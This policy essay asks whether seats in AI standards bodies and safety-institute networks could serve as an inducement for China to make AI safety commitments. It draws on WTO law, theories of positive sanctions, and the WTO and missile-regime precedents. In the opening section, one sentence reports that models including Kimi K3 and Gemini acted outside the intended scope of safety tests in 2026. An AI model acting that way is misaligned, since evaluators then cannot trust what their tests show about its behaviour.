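# Membership in AI standards bodies and safety-institute networks as an inducement for China

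## The bodies, the offer and the question

Membership in AI standards bodies and safety-institute networks is one benefit that the United States and its allies could offer China in return for commitments on AI safety. In these groups, governments or experts work out rules for AI systems or methods for testing them. To lower the risk from advanced AI, China might agree to limit what its developers build or release, or to be more open about what their models can do and what has gone wrong with them. An inducement is a benefit that one side offers on condition that the other does something it would not otherwise do. The benefit here is a seat, meaning any recognised right to take part in a body's work, from observing its meetings to voting or leading a committee.

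In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published in the week of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, advised low expectations because the two sides had different priorities, politics and business models. If such talks are to produce commitments that require China to give something up, Beijing will need a reason to make them.

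### Why a seat and not technology

The most familiar inducement in technology diplomacy is technology itself. A country with few engineers and no large data centres may accept conditions in return for training places, computing power or access to a good model. China, however, is close enough behind the United States in AI to build for itself most of what a donor could give. The state newspaper Global Times, in Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), called the Chinese model Kimi K3 the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Parameter count only loosely tracks ability, and the newspaper has every reason to flatter. But the German Marshall Fund also named Kimi K3, along with Google's Gemini, among the models that had acted outside the intended scope of safety tests in 2026,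 so Chinese developers seem to be running into some of the same problems as American ones.

China also offers benefits of this sort. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China is unlikely to make concessions to receive training when it already gives training to other countries.

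This evidence is indirect and does not cover every material benefit. Advanced chips are the obvious exception, since the United States restricts their export to China and Chinese firms want them. But unlike a seat, chips would add directly to a rival's capabilities, including those that the safety commitments are meant to restrain. Membership is therefore of interest as an inducement, and it might appeal to a country that can build its own models but did not write most of the rules of international technology. Whether Beijing places much value on helping to write rules is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on what the rules are and how much force they have.

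### What a standard is and how it gains force

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, describing or testing something, so that people who have never met can rely on the same specification. One standard, for example, sets the size of A4 paper. AI standards so far deal mostly with vocabulary, data quality, risk management and how organisations run their AI systems.

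Standards are voluntary by definition under the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement. The treaty defines a "standard" as a document from a recognised body that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods. Compliance with it is not mandatory. If a government makes the same content compulsory, the document is a "technical regulation".

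A voluntary standard can become binding, most simply through contracts. A hospital buying diagnostic software can require the supplier to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Once the supplier signs, meeting the standard is a contractual obligation. If enough large buyers do the same, a supplier that ignores the standard loses business even though no government has acted.

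Regulation is the second route. A legislature can copy a standard into law, or it can set a general goal and presume that firms following a particular standard meet it. The European Union's AI Act takes the latter approach for high-risk systems, using European standards. A firm may comply by other means, but then it has to show that they are good enough, and most firms would rather follow the standard.

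The third route is trade law, which makes international standards in particular worth arguing over. Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, a government that needs a technical regulation "shall use" the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis" for the regulation if that standard exists or is nearly complete. A voluntary standard therefore becomes the default text for compulsory regulations in every WTO member. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the international standard and serves a legitimate objective named in the treaty, such as health, safety or national security, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another country can challenge that presumption but bears the burden of rebutting it. A government that departs from the standard in a way that may significantly affect trade must instead publish a notice, notify the other members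 and take their comments into account. National bodies that write voluntary standards have similar duties and must also start from the international text.

Governments have lost trade cases for departing from international standards. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru against the European Communities, which had reserved the name "sardines" on tins for a single species, although an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier.

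The obligation has gaps, some of which matter for AI. Article 2.4 lets a government set aside an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate objective, and a government that regards a rival's AI as a security threat would probably try that argument. Article 1.4 excludes the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, which fall under a separate agreement on procurement. The treaty also covers products but not services. A robot or medical device with AI is plainly a product, but a chatbot used over the internet looks much more like a service, so it is uncertain how far the treaty covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Nonetheless, in a submission on its work in digital trade, the WTO reported enhanced discussions among members in its TBT Committee on international standards for critical and emerging technologies.

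Together, these routes give people who draft an international standard some influence over contracts and laws in countries where they have no authority. A firm that already does what the standard requires has little to change, while its competitors may have to redesign.

### The bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to medical equipment. Neither is part of a government or the United Nations. Their members are national standards bodies or committees, one per country, although in some countries, including China, the national body is part of the state. The two organisations handle AI through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), describes a work programme that covers terminology, data,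 trustworthiness, the testing of AI systems and ethical concerns. Countries vote on whether to begin a project, a working group of experts drafts the text, and the countries vote again on the drafts. SC 42 also works with the European committee that prepares standards for the AI Act, so a text that begins in SC 42 can end up in European regulation. ISO lists an American chairperson and secretariat for SC 42, but the convenors who lead its working groups come from many countries, and in 2024 one was Chinese.

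The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Companies, universities and other organisations can join its technical work, but they do not have the same standing as states. The ITU allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits by treaty. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary until a country writes them into its own law. They grew out of work on telephone networks and now extend to AI, particularly where it involves communications. The practical difference from ISO and IEC is that governments hold the vote in the ITU, which makes it a more comfortable setting for a country that prefers to settle technical questions between states.

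An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies advanced AI systems and tests them for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In their joint mission statement, the founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups the work of the American and British institutes into technical research (which includes evaluations), standards and international cooperation. An evaluation is a structured test in which an institute might, for instance, give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes and with how much help. Several institutes have dropped "safety" from their names, but governments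 are still founding them. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one, which will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with partners abroad toward common standards (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

Ten of these institutes and offices launched the network in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (here, the International Network). Its members compare methods, and early in 2026 they published a list of points on which they agreed. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network, sets out these points. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and should report enough of their method for others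 to repeat it. The members could not agree on other matters, such as how flexible a reporting template should be. In July they completed a first guidance document for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's best performance.

None of this binds anyone, and much of it is public, so a Chinese laboratory can read the guidance as easily as a British one. Non-members miss the discussion beforehand and any joint tests and unpublished results that members choose to share. At least one member treats that discussion as a place to pursue national aims. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, says the institute "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

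| Body | Who may join | Who decides on admission | Is China in? | What the body produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | National standards bodies, one per country, as voting participants or observers | The national body itself, by notifying the secretariat; existing participants hold no vote on it | Yes, as a voting participant | Voluntary international standards and technical reports on AI |
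| ITU | States; companies, universities and other organisations may take part in technical work | A UN member state joins by acceding to the ITU's founding treaties; a company needs its government's consent | Yes, as a member state | Voluntary Recommendations, and binding treaties on radio spectrum |
| International Network | Government-backed AI safety institutes and equivalent offices | No published rule; in practice, the existing members | No | Voluntary guidance and shared principles for testing advanced AI |

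### Open and invited membership

The entries on admission matter most for an inducement. A country that belongs to ISO or IEC can join SC 42 by saying that it wants to, and a member of the United Nations can join the ITU by accepting its treaties. China has done both. The International Network promises in its mission statement to engage countries in all regions by sharing information and tools, but the statement contains no procedure for applying to join. The United States convened the first meeting, and the network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at the start: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

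Trade law's test for telling the two kinds of body apart came out of a dispute over US rules on which tins of tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico argued that the United States should have followed a standard set under a regional dolphin-protection agreement. Under the TBT Agreement, an international body is one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, so Mexico had to show that a country that expressed interest in joining would automatically receive an invitation. It could not, because the existing parties decided on each invitation by consensus. The WTO Appellate Body concluded that the dolphin agreement was not "international" in the treaty's sense, and Mexico's argument from the standard failed. The test is demanding, and as IELP Blog's *Tuna* (2012) pointed out, the WTO would not pass it either, since a new member needs the consensus of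 existing members.

The International Network would very likely fail too. It does not claim to write international standards, so this has no immediate consequence, but it limits the value of a seat there. Guidance from a closed group of ten does not become the default text for other countries' regulations under Article 2.4. To gain that status, the guidance would have to pass through an open body such as SC 42, where China would have a vote on it. The network's influence is less formal. Its members include governments that may regulate advanced AI, and they are likely to turn first to the testing methods they developed together.

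Ordinary membership of SC 42 or the ITU cannot be an inducement, because China already has it and the United States has no power to grant or withhold it. A seat in the International Network could be one, because China lacks it and the network's members decide who joins. Chinese experts have already had some contact with the network. Individuals from Chinese institutions joined some of the meetings around its San Francisco launch, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggested going further and admitting particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers, as a way around the reluctance of the United States and its allies to include the Chinese government.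 IAPS proposed this as a way to include a country that matters for advanced AI, without asking for safety commitments in return. Offering a seat in exchange for such commitments would go beyond that proposal, and it makes sense only if Beijing wants the seat enough to give something up for it.

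## When membership works as an inducement

A government that wants a seat may still refuse to make concessions for it, because it expects to get one anyway or doubts that it ever will. Political scientists study such exchanges as "positive sanctions", a term in which "sanction" covers rewards as well as punishments. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), David Baldwin complained that political scientists had written a great deal about threats and very little about rewards, and he tried to define how the two differ.

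Baldwin distinguishes rewards from punishments by what the recipient expects when the other side begins trying to influence it. A reward leaves the recipient better off than it expected, and a punishment leaves it worse off. A $100 bonus is therefore not a reward to an employee who expected $200. An employer who says there will be no bonus without hard work is making a threat if the staff expected the bonus, and a promise if they did not.

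By this test, an American proposal to let China keep its vote in SC 42 in return for safety commitments would be a threat, even if phrased politely, because China expects to keep the vote. A place in the International Network would be a reward, because China doesn't have one and has no obvious reason to expect one. But if members hinted for a year that they would admit China and then attached conditions, Beijing would reasonably feel that they were demanding concessions for something they had already promised.

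Baldwin also insisted that an offer is a reward only if the recipient sees it as one. Many Americans saw foreign aid as a reward when the recipient countries did not. A government that watched ten others form a network without it might see an offer of admission as an offer to end a slight. Baldwin described a similar case, in which someone rocks a boat and offers to stop if the other passenger will row. The offer is attractive only because the boat is already rocking. A promise to lift export controls on chips works the same way, and Chinese officials who object to the controls are unlikely to feel grateful for it.

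### Inducement, engagement and socialisation

An inducement is a reward, in Baldwin's sense, with a condition attached. Many diplomatic invitations are instead unconditional engagement, in which a government invites another to join because it hopes contact will improve relations or behaviour over the years, without asking for anything specific in return. IAPS's suggestion to give Chinese researchers associate status is an example.

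One account of how engagement might work is socialisation, in which taking part in an institution changes a state without any bargain. In *Social States*, Alastair Iain Johnston looked for three ways this might have happened to China in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. A state's diplomats may mimic the other members, copying their procedures and vocabulary because that is the easiest way for a newcomer to cope. They may respond to social influence, changing what they do to win approval or avoid embarrassment. Or the other members' arguments may persuade them.

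Socialisation can run in both directions. *Pathways to Socialisation* (2022), an article on China and Russia, draws on Johnston to point out that China and the United States each accept some parts of the international order and contest others, so it is hard to tell who is socialising whom. In a network of AI institutes, Chinese and British evaluators might pick up each other's testing habits.

Recognition of status is part of what makes a seat attractive, but on its own it creates no obligation. A government can give recognition without a seat, through a state visit or a respectful speech, and often does so without conditions. Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, who have written on Chinese and Russian foreign policy, argue that a rising state may adopt a leading group's norms to gain entry, but will look for standing in other ways if the group seems closed to it.

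These differences affect when the network should admit China. If membership changes a country by socialising it, the network should admit China early so that Chinese experts start working with the others, but if membership is an inducement, the network should withhold it until China has made the commitment. Baldwin thought that rewards also tend to make the recipient more cooperative on other issues and in later dealings. He offered this as a tentative hypothesis, based on deduction, intuition and findings from other disciplines, and hoped that other scholars would test it on politics. If he was right, an inducement might also bring some of the benefits of engagement.

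### Five conditions

A seat works as an inducement only if China wants it, does not already have it and cannot get something as good elsewhere. The offerer must also be able to refuse it, and Beijing must believe that it will get the seat once it has made the commitment. The first two conditions come directly from Baldwin's definition, because something that a country does not care about or already has cannot improve on its expectations. Alternatives matter for the same reason, since they are part of what the country expects to have if it says no.

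The power to refuse a seat depends on what kind of good the seat is. Economists call something a club good if the supplier can keep people out and those inside can share it without leaving much less for each other. A private swimming pool is a club good, but street lighting is not, because nobody can stop a passer-by from using it. The International Network is closer to a club good. Taking part in SC 42 is more like street lighting from Washington's point of view, because membership is open. Leadership posts in such a body are a partial exception, because there are few of them and other members have a say in who gets them.

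Even there, refusing China membership withholds only the members' private exchanges and the standing of a member, since the guidance itself is public. Admitting China to a testing network could also make membership less valuable to everyone, including China. An institute that has found a way to make a model help with a cyberattack may describe it freely to nine friendly governments but much less freely with a rival in the room.

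China must also believe that the members would keep it out if it made no commitments. If the members conclude that Chinese evaluators would improve the tests, they would have a reason to admit China whether or not it committed to anything, and Beijing could wait. A stronger safety case for including China therefore makes it harder to demand commitments in return for membership.

Delivery is a problem because, as Baldwin noticed, a promise, unlike a threat, has to be carried out when it succeeds. Once the recipient complies, the offerer has to deliver, possibly after an election or after its officials have lost interest. In the International Network, the United States could promise to support China's admission but could not promise the votes of nine other members. If China had to act first, its officials would have good reason to discount the offer.

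Baldwin identifies two other problems with rewards. A government known for buying off its opponents gives others a motive to become opponents, or to pose as them. In AI, a country might delay a safety measure it already planned to adopt so that it could demand something in return. Rewards also leave some need for monitoring. The recipient has a reason to offer evidence of compliance, which helps, but that evidence may be false. This would be a serious problem for a promise about what developers do inside their own data centres.

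### What a seat is worth

A seat offers a country four benefits. It gives the country a chance to propose, amend or block a text before others adopt it. It also brings recognition as a country whose agreement matters. Members get information that outsiders do not, such as unpublished test results or early notice of where a standard is going. Their firms can also gain commercially, for example when a firm already complies with a new standard because its engineers helped to draft it.

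Washington's long argument over whether to admit China to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of governments that restrict missile exports, touched on all four. Shirley Kan (2015) summarised it for the US Congress in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. Supporters of including China in such groups said it wanted to be treated as a great power and would cooperate more if it had helped draw up the rules. Critics replied that MTCR membership would let China obstruct decisions, give it intelligence, exempt it from some sanctions and loosen controls on missile-related exports to it.

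The dangers critics list are more or less the reasons a country would want the seat, which makes an offer awkward to design. Existing members give up little by granting recognition, though the newcomer could embarrass them by behaving badly. They give up more by sharing influence and information, because they lose some control when another country can block a text and can't take back secrets it has learned. The members could offer a seat with recognition and little else, but the recipient would notice how little influence and information came with it.

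### Accepting or refusing

These considerations can be put together in a simple inequality. Let V be the value of the seat to China, C the cost of the commitment, and O the value of its outside option, which is what it can get without accepting. China should accept if

V − C > O

In a hypothetical example, a seat in a testing network is worth 10 points to Beijing: 4 for influence, 3 for recognition, 2 for information and 1 for commercial gain. In return, China must make a commitment, such as letting foreign evaluators examine the strongest Chinese models, with a downside Beijing puts at 6 points. Joining therefore yields a net gain of 4, so China should accept if its best alternative is worth 2.

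China's alternative to membership might improve if, for instance, it could get much of the same influence and recognition from the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's own proposal. If the alternative's value rises from 2 to 5, China should refuse the offer, even though the seat is worth the same as before and the commitment is no more burdensome. The offerer could still make the deal worthwhile by asking for less. If the commitment's burden were 4, accepting would leave China with 6, more than the 5 it would get from the alternative.

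| Invented case | Value of the seat | Cost of the commitment | Value minus cost | Outside option | Does China accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak alternative | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Strong alternative | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Strong alternative, smaller commitment | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Weak alternative, 70% chance that the seat arrives | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | No |

The last row deals with delivery. If China must commit first and thinks it has only a 70 percent chance of getting the seat afterwards, a seat worth 10 is worth 7 to China when it decides.

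China's outside option weakens the offer only to the extent that China would have to give it up to accept, or that the seat would duplicate it. China could sit in the International Network and keep running an organisation of its own. Suppose that organisation is worth 5, of which 3 points are influence and recognition that the seat would also supply. China would keep the other 2 if it accepted. Accepting would then give it 10 + 2 − 6 = 6, against 5 for refusing, so accepting is again the better choice.

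No government does this calculation, and different parts of a government would assign different values. A foreign ministry might care about the recognition while a technology company bears most of the burden. The inequality is still useful for understanding past cases because it separates questions that are easy to confuse: whether China wanted the seat, how burdensome the commitment actually was, and what else was in the offer.

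### Joining the World Trade Organization

China gave up a lot to join the WTO. It applied to the organisation's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in July 1986 and became a WTO member in December 2001. It had not always been so eager to join. In the 1980s many Chinese saw the GATT as a club in which rich countries imposed rules on poor ones, according to the US-China Business Council's *WTO Accession, Globalization, and a Changing China*.

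*Background Information on China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*, a summary by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, lists the commitments China made to join. China agreed to cut tariffs on the industrial goods that mattered most to American businesses from an average of 25 percent in 1997 to 7 percent, and on the most important farm goods from 31 percent to 14 percent. Tariffs on cars would fall from between 80 and 100 percent to 25 percent by July 2006. Foreign banks could do business in local currency with Chinese companies within two years and with individuals within five. China also promised to end export subsidies, publish and translate its trade laws, and set up independent tribunals to review official decisions.

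Some of the terms were harsher than those for ordinary members. Other members could use special safeguards to protect their producers and could measure Chinese subsidies against foreign prices instead of Chinese ones. They would also review China's compliance every year.

In return, China got membership rights, above all predictable access to other members' markets, along with a say in new trade rules and the power to bring disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade* notes, in its account of the American case for the deal, that the United States had to give up little. Supporters expected lower Chinese tariffs and better protection of intellectual property. They also hoped membership would speed China's transition to a market economy and give it a greater stake in setting global rules. The first two aims fit an inducement and the last two fit engagement, but American politicians did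 not distinguish between them. President Bill Clinton, quoted in Yeling Tan's *How the WTO Changed China*, called Chinese membership the most significant opportunity for positive change in the country since the 1970s.

The five conditions held reasonably well. In the late 1990s China was not yet a member, its leaders wanted it to be, and no other organisation offered anything close to membership. Refusal was believable, since the existing members had been negotiating for well over a decade without letting China in. Delivery was also fairly secure, because China's commitments and its admission were in the same legal agreement and took effect together.

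China then did much of what it had specifically promised. A Chinese vice-minister of commerce said, in remarks reported by Business Recorder, that the country's average tariff had fallen from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent and that it had made all the promised tariff cuts by 2010. China's State Council Information Office claimed more broadly, in *China and the World Trade Organization* (2018), that the country had faithfully fulfilled its commitments.

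American officials dispute this. USTR (2025) complained that after 23 years of membership China still ran a state-directed economy contrary to WTO norms. But in a report quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, the agency called China's compliance record poor but attributed the vast majority of the harm to China's economic model and far less to breaches of existing rules. Commitments with numbers and dates seem to have held up better than the hope that membership would change the system. If that carries over to AI, a promise to report a defined kind of incident within a fixed number of days would be safer to seek in return for membership than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

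The WTO has no ordinary procedure for expelling a member, so the other members could not remove China when they became dissatisfied. China still uses its membership rights, and in January 2026 a WTO panel ruled against American energy tax credits in a case China brought. The ruling annoyed USTR (2026), which called the existing rules inadequate.

China's accession to the WTO is weaker evidence for an AI offer than the size of its concessions suggests. China gained both a seat and secure access to the world's largest markets, and the record doesn't show how much each mattered. It might have made the same concessions for market access alone. It is also unclear how much of a sacrifice the commitments were for China's leaders. Hongyi Harry Lai found that President Jiang Zemin and Premier Zhu Rongji expected membership to help with foreign relations, trade, domestic reform and leverage over Taiwan,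 and that a small group of top leaders got around the opposition. According to an American account in Time, Zhu used accession to force through domestic reforms and fix them in agreements that would outlast his premiership.

For Zhu, then, some of the "concessions" were benefits. C in the inequality was lower than foreign negotiators might have thought, and for certain reforms it may have been negative. The reforms were still real, and outside commitments may have made them possible. But it is easier to use membership to help leaders do what they already want than to persuade them to make a sacrifice.

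### Outside the missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is closer to an AI safety network than the WTO is. Governments founded it in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts and technology for making them. It is an informal group with voluntary guidelines and admits new members by consensus.

China tentatively promised to follow the guidelines in 1991 and 1992, after the United States imposed sanctions over missile transfers to Pakistan. It repeated the promise in October 1994, after a second round of sanctions. The United States lifted the sanctions both times. China did not join the regime, so in these early exchanges it was trading pledges for sanctions relief.

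In 1998 the Clinton administration offered to back China's admission to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Diamond (1998), in *U.S. Renews Effort to Bring China into Missile Control Regime*, described the terms from a leaked White House memo. China would set up effective controls on missile exports, stop selling items covered by the regime to any non-member, and end all cooperation with Iran's ground-to-ground missile programmes. Besides backing admission, the United States would sign an agreement on space cooperation, issue a blanket waiver of the sanctions on satellite launches imposed after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and allow more American satellites to launch on Chinese rockets.

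Each launch could be worth between $40 million and $100 million. American officials hoped to persuade Beijing by stressing this business, and they do not seem to have expected the seat alone to be enough. Diamond noted that China had traditionally shown little interest in informal groups of this kind.

The November 2000 bargain between the United States and China did not include membership in the regime. China pledged not to help any country develop missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons and promised to publish export controls. Within an hour, the State Department announced that it would waive sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran and resume processing applications to launch satellites from China. Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that an embassy spokesman, when asked why China did not just join, said it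 saw no rush and observed that others had drawn up the regime without China. The remark can be read as indifference or as a complaint about having had no hand in the rules.

The United States soon concluded that Chinese firms were still supplying missile technology. In September 2001 it imposed sanctions on one of them, which effectively blocked satellite exports to China for two years. Beijing published its export regulations in August 2002, two months before a summit between Jiang and President George W. Bush. Kan took the timing as a sign that China viewed missile controls in the context of its relations with the United States.

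By 2004 China wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It began talks with the regime in February, according to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. In June its foreign ministry said the regime's chairman had promised "positive consideration" of its application, according to Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004). China formally applied in July.

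Part of the case for admitting China was that membership would support the improvement in its controls and prevent backsliding, as the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* argued. But the 34 members could not agree when they met in Seoul that October. In the weeks before the meeting, the United States had sanctioned eight more Chinese companies. A US official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* said of the Chinese, "They're not there yet." A year later the members chose not to take up the question again.

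China's written rules were no longer the main obstacle. According to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Chinese Missile Technology Control*, representatives of the regime were largely satisfied with China's lists of controlled items. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*, published in 2005, described the missile list as virtually identical to the regime's own but called enforcement the weakest part of the system. Chinese officials read the rules narrowly when deciding whether a buyer in a country such as Iran might use civilian technology for military purposes. China did not publish the number of licences it had refused. The article described a "bargain-embedded approach", in which Beijing complied narrowly and tactically and treated restraint as something to trade.

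In 2026, 22 years after China applied to join the regime, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed its application as under review. China's behaviour has partly changed. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to American government sources, the Chinese state has stopped transferring nuclear and missile items directly, but Chinese companies and individuals continue to supply programmes in Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. The State Department has gone further and found that China failed to keep its November 2000 pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

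The improvement is hard to attribute to the prospect of a seat. Sanctions relief and satellite launches were also at stake for most of the period, and Kan thought that the sanctions had influenced the firms they hit, some of which had begun to seek American training in export controls by 2006. The order of events also makes the link hard to establish. Beijing showed little eagerness to join while Washington was offering its support. By the time Beijing applied, it had issued the regulations that Washington had wanted, and the members were asking for better enforcement, which is slower to achieve and harder to prove.

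Club goods also explain some of this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) that China borrowed the regime's guidelines and control list when writing its regulations. Because both were public, China could use them without a seat, so the members did not have to offer one to get China to copy them. The remaining dispute was over intelligence, exemption from sanctions and a voice in decisions, the benefits that critics in Washington did not want China to have.

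The episode probably damaged trust on both sides. Chinese officials can accurately say that their country wrote the rules it was asked to write, heard that its application would get positive consideration, and then waited two decades. It is also accurate for American officials to say that Chinese firms went on selling. With this history in mind, an official in Beijing would think the United States unlikely to keep a promise to support a seat later, and an official in Washington would want China to keep its commitments before giving it anything.

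Admitting China first did not solve the problem either. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, accepted China in May 2004 with American support. Three weeks before the decision, China had signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The group's rules required buyers to accept inspections of all their declared nuclear facilities, which Pakistan did not, but exempted contracts signed before a supplier joined. Members of Congress warned at the time that the United States would lose leverage by letting China in. China went on to build further reactors at Chashma, and the United States maintains that only the first two were consistent with China's obligations to the group. Because China was already a member by then, the others could no longer make admission conditional on resolving whether further reactors were allowed.

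## The seats China already holds in ISO, IEC and ITU

China has been a full member of ISO, the IEC and the ITU for about 50 years or more, and Chinese nationals have led all three. Zhao Houlin was secretary-general of the ITU from 2015 to 2022, Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, and Shu Yinbiao was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022.

China could still want more from these bodies than it has. A country can send experts to every meeting but lead very few of the groups, or lead several groups and still fail to get its preferred text accepted. Memberships and registered experts show a country's presence, and posts such as chair or convenor show how much of the work it leads. Its influence on the standards that others end up using is much harder to observe, but the procedure for writing a standard gives some idea of where that influence could come from.

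### From proposal to publication

Chinese experts who wanted an international standard on testing whether AI models resist misuse would propose it to SC 42 through the Standardization Administration of China, the country's national body. They would have to follow a new rulebook, which ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced would take effect on 5 October 2026. It replaces the separate supplements that ISO, the IEC and their joint committee had used.

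SC 42's participating members first vote on whether to start work on a proposed standard. Two-thirds of those voting must support it, and at least five members must promise to supply experts. Each country has one vote in the joint committee and its subcommittees (ISO/IEC, 2026), so registering more experts does not help China win the ballot. China has to find at least four other countries willing to supply experts.

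If the proposal passes, a working group drafts the text. National bodies appoint its members, but they take part as individual experts and work by consensus. The convenor arranges meetings, leads the search for agreement and reports the group's recommendations to SC 42. Convenors must set aside their national position, but they have some discretion, for instance over how long to spend on a disputed clause or when to treat a draft as ready.

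A project leader is responsible for the document itself. Since October a project may also have a project editor, who helps with the drafting and checks that the text follows the house rules. According to a circular from ISO (2026), the project leader does this job if nobody else has it. Whoever edits the text turns dozens of comments into wording, and busy delegates tend to react to that draft instead of writing their own. But if an editor slanted the text, members would soon object, because they see each new version and can comment again.

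The draft then goes to the national bodies in SC 42 for comment. The aim is again consensus, which here means resolving substantial objections. When it is unclear whether there is consensus, the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote can be enough.

The draft then goes to an enquiry ballot, in which every national body in ISO and the IEC may vote, including those outside SC 42. They have 12 weeks to vote, according to an ISO guide (2020). The draft passes if, excluding abstentions, two-thirds of SC 42's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

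SC 42 had 49 participating members in September 2025. If all of them voted and nobody else did, a draft would need 33 votes in favour to meet the two-thirds requirement, and 13 votes against would defeat it because they would be more than a quarter of the total. China therefore cannot block a standard alone, but it could with 12 allies. Thirteen votes against would also defeat a draft that China leads.

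An approved draft can go straight to publication. If the text has changed significantly since the ballot, it goes to a final two-month yes-or-no vote with the same pass mark, according to ISO's page on voting.

SC 42 also produces two lesser kinds of document that do not require a ballot of all national bodies. A technical specification covers a subject not yet settled enough for a full standard, and it needs approval from two-thirds of the subcommittee's participating members that vote. A technical report only gives information, so it needs just a simple majority.

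All these projects now have 36 months to win approval. A full standard can get one extension of up to a year, after which ISO cancels the project automatically. The deadline may give opponents a little more power than the voting rules do, since a country that cannot defeat a draft might be able to keep raising objections until the deadline passes.

SC 42 seems to settle most disagreements before they reach a formal vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records the resolutions as unanimous unless otherwise noted. A well-prepared convenor or editor probably matters more in such a body than a single national vote.

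### China's share of the work

In December 2025, the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 had over 100 experts registered across SC 42's working groups. Chinese experts had led six published documents and were leading five more. These figures come from the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), which covers a meeting the committee held that month. The report is by the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), a project that follows Chinese standards work, funded by the European Commission, the EFTA secretariat and Europe's three standards organisations.

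The number of experts has grown through recruitment. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), written in July, put the total at 106 and noted that the committee had recruited 23 in 2024. The committee also planned to submit more proposals, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and take leadership roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects across the committee. China therefore supplied about an eighth of the experts. It had led 15 percent of the published documents and was leading 8 percent of the active projects. This is a large share for one of 49 participating members, but well short of control, and not obviously out of proportion for a country with so much of the world's AI industry.

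The six published documents also differ in status. Two are full international standards, one on data quality and one on the architecture of systems that organise knowledge. Two are technical specifications, and the other two are technical reports, which contain no requirements. Most of the subjects are fairly dry, such as the computing devices used for machine learning.

SESEC reported that Chinese experts convened two of SC 42's five main working groups, Working Group 2 on data and Working Group 5 on computational approaches. SC 42's own plan, from three months earlier, also lists a Chinese convenor for Working Group 5 but lists an American for Working Group 2. Working Group 2 may have changed convenors in between, or one of the documents may be wrong.

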